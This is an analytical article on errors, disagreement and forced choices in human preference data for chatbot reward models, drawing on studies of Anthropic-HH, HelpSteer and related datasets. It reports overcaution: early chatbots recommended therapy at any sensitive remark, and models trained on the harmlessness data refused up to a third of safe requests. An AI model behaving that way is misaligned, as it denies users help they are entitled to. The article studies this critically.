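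Here the reward model made the mistake, so this is only indirect evidence about annotators. Bai and colleagues suggest the mistake may instead have occurred because Anthropic's researchers wrote the false answer themselves, while the reward models had trained only on text from language models. The correct label also depends on the standard. Some users would rather have a mostly accurate explanation than none, and that preference isn't a factual error. But workers had instructions not to reward false statements or a model that pretends to look things up, so preferring the false answer is a mistake by that standard.

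A year later, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provided direct evidence about annotators by testing whether a confident tone hides errors from them. Five language models summarised news, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some responses assertive and others cautious. Crowdworkers then checked each response for seven kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them. The table leaves out responses that refused the request.

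| Style of response | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers rated the assertive responses as the most accurate and the cautious ones as the least, the reverse of the researchers' ranking. Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they found only about one in five of the errors in the normal responses and one in eleven in the assertive ones, compared with more than half in the cautious ones.

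The researchers knew what they were testing, and their figures are rough. The 300 responses covered five styles, so each percentage is based on about 60 responses at most. The differences between styles in that column could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for sampling error to explain.

Inattention doesn't explain it well either. In a companion experiment, the team included responses written for a different prompt, and crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. The workers were also told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair, and the median pay of just over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error. That is enough time to notice that a response answers the wrong question, but not to research every claim.

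The companion experiment also helps explain why an honest "I don't know" tends to lose. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a response's overall rating more than any other error, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

These models were from 2023, but people still miss errors in the answers of newer ones. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write two long factual answers to each prompt, then added errors to one of them. Human annotators called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the more accurate answer in 76.8% of the rest, or about 63% of all pairs. If they had been forced to choose and had split the ties evenly, about 28% of the labels would have been wrong. Both answers came from the same model, so differences in style did little to help or distract the annotators.

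Even experts and screened annotators can miss errors or see ones that aren't there. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in its AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to review them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test marked errors in text, and the researchers judged only 45.3% of a sample of 108 marks to be correct. Neither study used preference comparisons, but annotators also need to spot errors when they compare two factual answers.

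*Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' choices between chatbots that search the web and cite what they find. Users preferred responses with more citations, and citations irrelevant to the claim helped a response almost as much as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). As with the broken links, users seem to have given more weight to the presence of a source than to its content.

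Researchers judging scientific answers in *SciArena* (2025) behaved differently, preferring citations that were relevant and correctly attached to a claim. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons, controlling for length and content. A response with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. In a second, much smaller dataset, annotators with PhD-level training penalised responses whose citations didn't match their reference lists.

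The annotators in both datasets knew the fields they were judging and could open the cited sources. The comparison with Search Arena can't separate the effects of expertise and access, and the questions also differed. Still, it suggests that annotators who know the field and have the sources in front of them can largely avoid the mistake of rewarding a citation merely for being there.

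## Contested preferences: taste, criteria and thresholds

A preference is contested when two people who read the responses carefully and know the relevant facts would still choose differently, and neither choice would be a mistake. If two annotators disagree because one misread a response or didn't know that a claim in it was false, that mistake explains their disagreement, which doesn't show that the preference is contested.

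Yeh and colleagues give examples from Anthropic-HH of three reasons annotators can disagree. The best answer may depend on the user's tastes or circumstances, annotators may judge by different qualities, or they may set different standards for the same quality. More information about the user would settle some of these disagreements and clearer instructions would settle others, but some would remain even with both.

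### Three examples

A user asks what to visit in San Diego, gets a list that includes Little Italy, hiking trails and the zoo, and asks for more. The chosen response suggests Legoland and the zoo, while the rejected response suggests shops in the North Park neighbourhood and local craft beer. Yeh and colleagues point out that a Lego fan would prefer the chosen response and a keen shopper would prefer the rejected one.

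More context would settle most of this. If the user had mentioned two small children, few annotators would send the family to a brewery. Clearer instructions would not help, because annotators still wouldn't know what an unknown tourist enjoys. The crowdworker who made the original choice was also the person asking, and may have had a firm preference and a good reason for it. The conversation doesn't record that reason, so anyone who rereads it has to guess. There is also a reason other than taste to prefer the response that suggests shops, even for someone who hates shopping: the user asked for more suggestions, and the chosen response repeats the zoo.

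In the second example, a user wants a program that reads books aloud. The model asks about budget and file format, and the user replies that most of the books are in epub. The chosen response asks about budget and format again. The rejected response recommends a program called "Leechbook", mentions Amazon Kindle and breaks off mid-sentence. Yeh and colleagues present this as a conflict between two criteria, since a follow-up question could lead to a more precise recommendation, while a direct answer is quicker.

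These responses are a poor example of a real conflict. The user had already answered half of the follow-up question, and an annotator who looked up "Leechbook" and found no such program would have a factual objection to the direct answer. A cleaner test would compare a useful question with a correct answer, and people would probably still disagree about which is better.

Context, such as the user saying they were in a hurry, would help annotators agree a little more, and instructions would help more than context. A developer could decide that the chatbot should ask at most one question before it answers, and annotators who followed that rule would mostly agree. But their agreement would reflect the developer's decision, and the rule wouldn't change the preferences of users who like being asked questions.

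Liu and colleagues used instructions of this kind for individual comparisons to build the Skywork-Reward-V2 data. Language models tagged each comparison by how objective and how controversial the preference was, listed the qualities a user would want, and drafted a guideline for judging it. Human annotators checked and edited this material for the comparisons they labelled, then made the final judgement. Such a guideline can make labels more consistent, but it also fixes in advance which criterion takes priority.

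In the third example, a user who has just moved to a new city asks how to meet people. In the chosen response, the model says that it isn't an expert on social networking and offers to connect the user with a service that can help. The rejected response describes research on friendship and job-hunting, credits the sociologist Mark Granovetter's book *Getting a Job* to someone else, and doesn't suggest anything the user could do. According to Yeh and colleagues, an annotator with a high threshold for helpfulness would call both responses bad, while one with a low threshold would find the chosen response slightly better.

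These two annotators might well make the same choice if both had to pick one response. Different thresholds reverse a pick only when a response must pass one test before its other qualities count. Suppose two other annotators agree that a response must be safe and that, among safe responses, the more useful one wins. They also agree that response A is more useful than B but riskier. One considers A's small risk acceptable and picks A, while the other rules A out and picks B.

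Two annotators with different thresholds may still disagree after learning more about the user, but instructions could help them agree. Examples of responses that just pass and just fail would show them where the developer sets the limit. Without such examples, a split vote is hard to interpret. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines labels that separate hateful posts from merely offensive ones, with three annotators per post. It acknowledges that a two-to-one split could come from a real difference in thresholds or from one person misreading the post.

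### What happens when annotators get more context

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested how much disagreement extra context removes. They took 3,580 prompts from five chatbot evaluation datasets. GPT-4o classed 76% of the prompts as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, and a prompt could belong to more than one class.

Three language models agreed that 1,881 of the prompts needed context. The team had models write follow-up questions and answers for these prompts. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has high blood pressure. People then compared responses from three pairs of chatbots. For each pair and condition, three people judged each of 100 examples.

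| Chatbots compared | No context | Context for the evaluators | Context for the evaluators and the chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Each figure is the average share of judgements that match the majority. Context raised this share by 3 to 9 points, but only the largest increase is statistically significant. Even with context, the evaluators agreed only modestly, given that three people choosing at random between two responses would score 75%, or 63% if they also called a tie a third of the time.

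Some of the increase may come from closer reading, because evaluators who received context had to start by checking whether each response met each of the user's stated needs. Context also produced more ties. The majority called a tie in 4 to 11% of examples without context, depending on the chatbots, compared with 14 to 20% when both evaluators and chatbots had it. When both responses suited the user, people often had no clear favourite. Evaluators with context also relied less on style and more on content in their written reasons.

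Evaluators agreed much more when one response met more of the user's needs than the other. This fits the San Diego case, in which one fact about the user could decide which response was better. But evaluators still disagreed in many cases after they had several such facts, so missing context cannot explain all of the disagreement.

### Why annotators diverge in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Anthropic-HH has one original label per comparison, so measuring how often annotators disagree requires other data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used two datasets in which several people judged each pair.

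| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| What annotators did | Picked a response or a tie, and marked the preference as slight or significant | Scored each response from 1 to 5 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

MultiPref has 10,461 pairs built from 5,323 prompts, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a study that trained reward models on it. Two of the four annotators for each pair had a graduate degree in the relevant subject, and the other two were ordinary crowdworkers. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 US-based crowdworkers, who scored responses rather than comparing them directly. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference in scores, treating one point as a slight preference and two or more as a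 significant one.

A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better. The researchers left out pairs for which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference, so the two rates understate how often people disagree at all. The difference between 39% and 24% is hard to interpret because a fourth annotator adds another chance of disagreement, and scoring responses separately is a different task from comparing them.

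To find out why annotators diverged, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they applied the list the same way.

| Class | Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
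| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

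The columns add up to 161% and 162% because a pair can have several causes, about 1.6 on average. For example, if one response is longer, uses more headings and assumes a more expert reader, the coders would record all three differences. The refusal causes overlap by design, since two of them give the reason for a refusal and the other two describe what the annotators were comparing.

Many of these causes correspond to the three kinds of contested preference in Anthropic-HH. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be a server for PostgreSQL, a database program. One response describes what such a server does, and the other plays the part and waits for a command. The user could resolve the disagreement by explaining which they meant. An explanation of Schrödinger's cat can suit a beginner or a physicist, so knowing more about the user would help there too. Choosing between two recipes for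 refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" is only a matter of taste. When annotators disagree about whether a chatbot should help design a video game about overthrowing the US government, it is probably because they set different limits on acceptable risk.

Verbosity, the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, doesn't fit neatly into any one category. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. An annotator might prefer the long answer as a matter of taste, because they value thoroughness over brevity, or because they imagine a user with plenty of time.

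The frequencies depend heavily on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which helps explain why safety refusals appear in 16% of its diverging pairs and in none of HelpSteer2's. The samples are also small. Even with 100 pairs, the 14% figure for errors would have a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way.

The coders agreed only moderately about what caused each disagreement. Kappa, which here counts two coders as agreeing only if they assigned exactly the same set of causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets was somewhat higher, at 0.68 and 0.62. This agreement is respectable for ten overlapping categories, but coders who had studied the same list still often explained the same disagreement differently.

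### Is most disagreement something other than error?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators result from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". They report that style, complexity, underspecified prompts and similar factors influence more than 75% of the disagreements.

The divergence rates alone can't establish that annotators disagree because their tastes differ. Suppose that every pair had a right answer and that each annotator independently picked the wrong response 10% of the time. Four annotators would then split on 1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴, or about 34%, of pairs, and three would split on 27%. These figures aren't far from the real 39% and 24%, even though mistakes cause all the disagreement in the example.

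The argument therefore depends on the coding. The "errors" category covers errors in the responses. None of the ten causes covers annotator mistakes, such as misreading a response or clicking the wrong button. The 14% and 24% therefore don't measure how often annotators made mistakes, and subtracting them from 100% doesn't give the share of disagreements that reflect real preferences.

Zhang and colleagues recognise that an error in a response can divide annotators in two ways. One annotator may notice the error while another misses it, and the one who missed it has probably made a mistake. Or both may notice it but disagree about how much it matters, which makes the preference contested. Their category for such disagreements includes both cases.

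Mistakes can also be recorded under the other causes. An annotator might skim a 356-word answer about necklaces, assume that such a long answer must be thorough and pick it, while a colleague reads both answers and prefers the short one. A coder would see a large difference in length and record "verbosity", just as for two careful readers with different tastes. The earlier finding that crowdworkers overlook most factual errors in confidently written answers suggests that such mistakes happen in practice.

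The coding also lacks a comparison group, because the researchers looked for causes only in pairs on which annotators had diverged. Chatbot responses often differ in length and format, so coders would probably find such differences in many pairs on which everyone agreed. To show that verbosity causes disagreement, the researchers would need to find it more often in diverging pairs than in the rest.

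Even so, good evidence supports them. In the rereading of Anthropic-HH, even annotators who knew the dataset well disagreed, and the researchers rarely attributed this to carelessness. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence by recording what annotators read. They blurred the text of 1,000 helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic-HH and had 300 crowdworkers uncover it by moving the mouse. Three people judged each comparison.

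Skimming does not seem to explain most of the disagreement, because annotators who disagreed had read about as much as those who agreed (57% of the words, against 58%). Readers skip many short words, so nobody comes close to 100%. Those who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. The researchers had already dropped judgements in which the annotator read less than a tenth of the words, but these made up only 1.9% of the total.

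The experiment can't rule out every kind of carelessness. Annotators may have uncovered words without understanding them, and the unusual interface may have made them more attentive than they would be in ordinary annotation work. Most annotators also skipped words near the ends of responses, especially the responses they went on to reject. If everyone skips the same closing paragraph, everyone can miss the same falsehood and agree on the wrong label, and studying disagreements would not reveal the error.

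Some disagreements reflect neither mistakes nor settled tastes. Annotators who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as indecision. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they made the same choice only 68% of the time, so some of the disagreement between people must come from choices that the same person would not repeat.

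The coding does support the narrower conclusion that most pairs on which annotators disagreed contain a difference that could reasonably divide careful people, and that a developer who treats the minority label as an error will often be wrong. The coding does not measure how many annotators read both responses and chose based on that difference.

### Seven readers and sixty stories

Asking annotators to compare responses on separate qualities, as well as overall, should make it easier to see whether they apply different criteria. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) did this with short stories. Seven English and psychology students read 60 pairs of stories, each pairing GPT-5 with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. For each pair, they said which story was better overall and which was stronger in authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect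 and narrative complexity.

The seven readers barely agreed with one another. Pairs of readers picked the same story overall 51.9% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, averaged 0.07 over the six questions. The researchers nevertheless argue that the readers weren't answering at random, because each was consistent in their own way. Six of the seven readers had a quality on which their picks matched their overall picks fairly well, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. The qualities that best predicted the overall pick also varied between readers. Two relied on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave weight to a wider range. In their comments, some readers valued a clear narrative over emotional immediacy, and others the reverse.

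Readers with different criteria would look this consistent, but so would readers who picked a favourite for no particular reason and then credited it with more authenticity and engagement. If the readers differed only in how they weighed the qualities, they should also have agreed about which story had more of each. But agreement ranged from only 52% on narrative complexity to 59% on empathy, so most of the disagreement arose before they weighed the qualities.

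The researchers also cite three pairs on which all seven readers agreed as a sign that the readers could recognise a clear difference in quality. Seven people choosing at random would agree on about one pair in 60, so three is only weak evidence. In the September 2026 version of the study, the researchers were more cautious and listed fatigue and noise among the possible causes of the low agreement. The readers also could not call a tie, so some of their picks may not reflect a preference.

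The stories in each pair were close in quality, and this probably matters more as chatbots improve. People with different tastes still reject a response that is plainly worse, but taste has more influence on the pick when both are good. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* warns that when agreement is near chance, a majority vote depends heavily on which readers took part. A different group of seven could easily reverse the result.

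### What pooling the labels discards

When several annotators label each pair, their labels are often combined into one, typically by majority vote. This removes some random mistakes but also minority preferences. Some datasets lose the disagreement before labels are combined. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out samples on which annotators disagreed strongly, and Zhang and colleagues could study them only after the dataset's creators supported releasing the individual labels. Reward models trained on combined labels then score the two responses almost as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

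Pooling preferences serves more people poorly when a chatbot has to settle several matters of taste at once. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a user who holds minority preferences on formality, level of detail and communication style, and so gets a chatbot that is wrong for them in all three respects. Such users may be rare, but many more people will find the chatbot wrong for them in one or two respects. If 70% of people share the majority view on each matter and the three views are independent, a chatbot that always follows the majority will suit only 0.7³, or about 34%, of people in every respect.

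Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried to measure how often choosing a single best response discards others that people also find acceptable. They wrote prompts based on online discussions in Malaysia, generated three responses to each, and recruited 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses as acceptable or not. The final data covered 107 prompts, each judged by three participants. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of those three, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one other response with majority support.

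The participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two responses with majority support. The 79% figure therefore shows that participants accepted responses readily, not that the extra responses reflected different valid points of view. Someone can also find two responses acceptable and still prefer one. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of such differences, because some show a coherent local, practical or cultural basis for accepting a response that didn't win.

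Chua and colleagues illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. One annotator may prefer a response that gives 1957 and another a response that gives 1963, without either being careless or misinformed. A response that gives both dates and explains the difference could satisfy both annotators. But if the comparison offers only "1957" and "1963", a majority vote will record one date as better.

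## When the chosen response is hallucinated, off-topic or harmful

Some of the chosen responses in Anthropic-HH contain made-up information, are irrelevant to the question or help with something dangerous. The annotator may have mistakenly rejected a sensible alternative, but both responses may have been bad, or the irrelevant one may have been safer. The October 2024 study by Yeh and colleagues includes an example of each.

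### Alien overlords, a number joke and a dog whistle

In one conversation, a user who has been asking how to restrain someone asks whether hurting him would make him fight less. The chosen response goes off topic, giving advice about aliens and suggesting building a spaceship or bargaining with "your alien overlords" for a planet. The rejected response says it probably wouldn't work and would be more likely to provoke him. Yeh and colleagues coded the label as a mistake because the rejected response is shorter, discourages the violence and contains nothing made up.

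The conversation reads like red teaming, in which workers clicked the more harmful response and the dataset lists the other one as chosen. A worker who forgot this and clicked the better response would have produced this label. A worker might also have judged the chosen response less harmful because a ramble about aliens can't help anyone hurt somebody, and because it does warn that a physical fight would make things worse. But the rejected response is a plain warning, which is hard to see as more harmful, so the label is probably a mistake even if only harm counts.

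In another conversation, a user explains the joke "Why was Six afraid of Seven?", which works because "eight" sounds like "ate". The chosen response speculates that "eight" refers to the Eight Immortals of Chinese mythology, who might turn into an eight-legged monster. The rejected response asks for the homophone of "seven" and "ate". Both responses miss the joke. An annotator might still prefer the first for being playful or the second for being short, but either label would mark a failed answer as preferred.

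One pair that Yeh and colleagues put in this category is less clear. A user asks what is wrong with Netflix. One response is that shows disappear before viewers finish them, and the other is that new titles take months to arrive. They call both claims misinformation. But streaming services do lose licensed shows, and often get them months after broadcast, so an annotator could fairly call both responses exaggerated and still prefer one.

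In the third example, a user asks whether a dog whistle would get a reaction from the neighbourhood dogs. The chosen response explains the political meaning of "dog whistle", a coded message to certain voters, and asks if that is what the user meant. The rejected response describes the actual whistle. Yeh and colleagues consider the user's plan harmful, so they see the chosen response as safer but irrelevant and the rejected one as relevant but riskier. They put the pair in the different-criteria category because the choice depends on whether harmlessness or relevance comes first.

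A relevant answer about dog whistles carries little risk, because most people know what the whistles do and the likely result is that some dogs bark. Most annotators would probably choose the relevant answer. When such an answer would help someone commit a serious crime, however, a careful annotator may well prefer a completely off-topic response.

Swapping the chosen and rejected responses would therefore fix only the alien example. In the joke example, it would replace one failed answer with another. In the dog whistle example, it would put relevance above harmlessness, which is less a correction than a decision about what the chatbot should do.

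### What a forced choice hides

Yeh and colleagues argue that annotators who can't answer "both are bad" have to pick at random or rely on trivial details. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences, but a random choice that a worker marked as a stronger preference would remain in the data and look genuine.

When workers choose between two bad responses based on a trivial detail, their labels create a bias, whereas random picks would only add noise. Suppose workers pick the longer response in 60% of these pairs because it seems to have taken more effort. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in favour of the longer response. The reward model may then give longer responses the same bonus on prompts where good answers exist.

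Some choices between bad responses give real information about which failure is worse. Chehbouni and colleagues found that workers on the harmlessness task often favoured a response that had failed completely over a toxic one, a preference the researchers call understandable. But the label "chosen" can look like a recommendation, when the worker only meant that the other response was worse.

### What the harmlessness task left out

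Chehbouni and colleagues sorted 4,200 chosen responses from the harmlessness data into three groups. They judged 43.7% harmful and 44.5% unhelpful, meaning that the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand it. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, because the model either refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.

The exact shares are uncertain because only one person classified each response. Some red teamers also asked ordinary questions, such as what the model would write with alphabet soup, and the categories have no obvious place for ordinary answers to them. Still, so few responses were acceptable that correcting even a fairly large number of misclassifications wouldn't make this a set of good examples.

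The way Anthropic collected the data helps explain the shortage. Because red teamers continued from the more harmful response, the model had often already agreed to help by the second or third turn. In one of Yeh's examples, the model has given advice on a burglary, the user asks a follow-up question, and both new responses give more advice without discouraging the burglary.

The responses also came mostly from a weaker model. According to Bai and colleagues, about 42,000 of the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons used the project's first model, which had no training on the workers' preferences. Only 44,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons used that model. The rest mostly used improved models, so the helpfulness data includes many more good answers.

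Bai and colleagues report that some of their early chatbots gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that training had put too much emphasis on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. A chatbot can score very well on harmlessness with a reply like "I can't answer that", and learning to recognise dangerous requests is easier than learning to be useful.

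They would have preferred a chatbot that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to change the user's mind, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator". But beyond the first turn, their models never saw a sophisticated response to a harmful request. The data, they write, "only tells models what *not* to do". They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to have workers choose the best response in future harmlessness data. An early trial of that task had confused some workers, so it would need clearer instructions.

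### What training does with a bad pair

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that a comparison teaches a reward model to rank two responses but not what makes a response good in an absolute sense. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a label doesn't show whether both responses were excellent or both were terrible. The model has to learn that from other comparisons, and few of those in the harmlessness data include a good response.

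A correctly ranked pair of bad responses can still help a reward model, because it teaches the model that one failure is worse than another. Pairs like this do more damage when developers use the chosen response as a text to imitate. Supervised training, which often comes before DPO, makes the chatbot more likely to reproduce its training examples word for word. When those examples are the chosen responses, the penalty for each is

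−log π(chosen response | prompt)

The rejected response doesn't appear in this formula, so the chatbot learns to write the chosen response even when it is the alien one, or a harmful one that another worker picked only because the alternative was worse.

DPO compares the two responses, so it can learn from a bad pair without making the chosen response more likely. If training halves the probability of the chosen response and cuts that of the rejected response to a quarter of its starting value, the gap between their implied scores still grows by β ln 2. This lowers DPO's loss even though both responses have become less likely. But DPO starts from a chatbot already trained to write the chosen responses. Anthropic's original procedure had no such supervised stage, so this problem mainly affects people who later used its data for supervised training.

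Chehbouni and colleagues took three older models and applied supervised training on chosen responses, followed by DPO. They trained one version of each model on only the helpfulness data and another on all of Anthropic-HH. They then tested how often each version refused safe and unsafe requests.

| Model | Safe requests refused, helpfulness data only | Safe requests refused, all data | Unsafe requests refused, helpfulness data only | Unsafe requests refused, all data |
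|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 34% | 0.1% | 61% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16% | 1.4% | 44% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26% | 1.0% | 63% |

The models learned something about danger from the harmlessness data, since they refused unsafe requests roughly two to three times as often as safe ones. But they also seem to have learned from the failed responses in it. GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 0.1% of its responses after training on the helpfulness data alone, but in 20% after training on all the data, and some of that 20% apologised for not understanding the question. Chehbouni and colleagues think this probably reflects the many chosen responses in which the original model hadn't understood either.

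The refusal rates may include some of these failures, because the test matched phrases such as "I'm sorry" and didn't check whether the model had recognised a danger. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of supervised training from that of DPO. The apologies are consistent with models copying bad chosen responses, but measuring how much of the problem comes from copying would require a version trained with DPO alone.

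There is also evidence against discarding every poor pair. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that models can learn surprisingly well from the difference between two weak responses. The gains depended on the size of the difference and the quality of the chosen response, and some differences produced none. The result doesn't directly cover harmful or invented answers, since weak responses aren't necessarily unacceptable, but it suggests that a pair of poor responses is worth keeping when one is clearly better. That wouldn't apply to the joke about Seven, where it's hard to say what the chatbot should learn from the difference.

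### Letting annotators reject both responses

The obvious remedy is to let annotators say that both responses are bad. In the 2025 version of their paper, Yeh and colleagues report that the feedback became more reliable when they reread the response pairs themselves with "both are good" and "both are bad" as added options. But they didn't ask a second group to judge the same pairs without those options, so their study can't show that the options made the feedback more reliable.

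Extra options such as "both good" and "both bad" can create new disagreements. In one Anthropic-HH example, a user asks when Black Friday sales start. One response says it depends on the business, and the other says generally not until November. Some of Yeh's annotators called both responses good because they are correct, while others called both bad because they say so little. The two groups might still have agreed on which response was better.

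Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA have collected human judgments in several formats. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators rated responses individually on helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons to a later set of rated responses, with the option "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same options for a new dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could instead answer "about the same".

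| Dataset | Can annotators call a tie? | Can they say that both are bad? | What happens to unclear or bad pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Only by choosing a button near the middle | No | Researchers drop the weakest preferences |
| HelpSteer | Yes, by giving equal ratings | Yes, by giving two low ratings | The ratings remain |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | No | Yes | Pairs whose average preference rounds to zero stay out of training |
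| HelpSteer3-Preference | No | Yes | One "neither" vote removes the pair, and averages of zero stay out of training |
| Memory-Aware Reward Modeling | Yes | No | Only "much better" picks serve to test models |

A "neither" button keeps bad pairs from being recorded as real preferences, but it also leaves less data. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference rule, one "neither" vote removes a pair. If each annotator has a 5% chance of rejecting both responses in a borderline pair, three annotators will remove it 14% of the time and five will remove it 23%. The rule therefore discards some pairs that most annotators found usable, and it discards more of them as annotators are added.

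Dropping ties can discard far more data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared answers to legal questions using fixed rules instead of human picks, and kept only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. When the supplied documents didn't contain the answer, the rules checked only whether each response declined to answer. A pair counted as a tie if both responses attempted an answer or both correctly declined. Dropping these pairs also removed the information that both responses had failed in the first case and succeeded in the second.

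Wang and colleagues left a tie button out of HelpSteer2-Preference for a different reason. They wanted annotators to look for small differences rather than avoid choosing. To support this, they report that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs that had received equal helpfulness ratings.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team averaged only the three most similar judgements. If everyone tossed a coin to choose between "slightly better" for one response and "slightly better" for the other, the result would look consistent 25% of the time with three annotators and 62.5% of the time with four. With five it would always look consistent, because at least three of them must match. Some of the 45.5% surely reflects real preferences, but the filtering makes it impossible to tell how much. Even after this filtering,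 22% of the averages rounded to zero, and the team had to leave those ties out of training.

Separate ratings keep more information about bad pairs. If both responses to the joke about Seven receive the lowest rating, a reward model can learn that both are bad. It learns nothing about them if a "neither" button is used only to filter out such pairs. *HelpSteer* notes that ratings also take less work when there are many responses, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of responses. But two responses can receive the same rating even though people would prefer one of them, which is why Wang and colleagues also collected comparisons.

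They tested reward models trained on ratings, on comparisons and on both, using the same prompts and responses. RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons, gave these results:

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength of preference | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, giving more weight to strong preferences | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

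A further adjustment raised the combined model's score to 94.1. Ratings and comparisons therefore seem to complement each other, but the differences are small, and sampling error could move any one of these scores by nearly a point. The benchmark also tests only whether a reward model ranks two responses correctly, not whether it can detect that both are bad. By 2025, Wang and colleagues themselves considered RewardBench no longer relevant for top models, because those models scored near the maximum and some of the benchmark's correct answers could be identified by their formatting.

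The two NVIDIA studies don't isolate the effect of the "neither" button. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference beat earlier ones by about 10 percentage points on two newer benchmarks, but the dataset was also built with specialist annotators, harder prompts and stricter filtering, any of which could explain the gain.

The quality of the annotation may matter more than its format. Wang and colleagues (2024) cite earlier tests of reward models built on Llama 3 70B, using the part of RewardBench that measures how well models distinguish good answers from great ones. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored no more than 60% after training on Anthropic-HH or the original HelpSteer, even though HelpSteer's annotators had rated every response separately. Training on HelpSteer2, which also uses separate ratings but has better quality control, raised the score above 80%.

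## Labels with no stable preference behind them

Some preference labels are unreliable because the annotator has no preference to record. Someone who has to choose between "Hello, how can I help?" and "Hi there, how can I help?" may not care which one a chatbot uses, but must still pick one. The resulting label is neither a mistake, which misrecords a preference the annotator has, nor a contested preference, which requires people who want different things.

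### Answers without a settled preference

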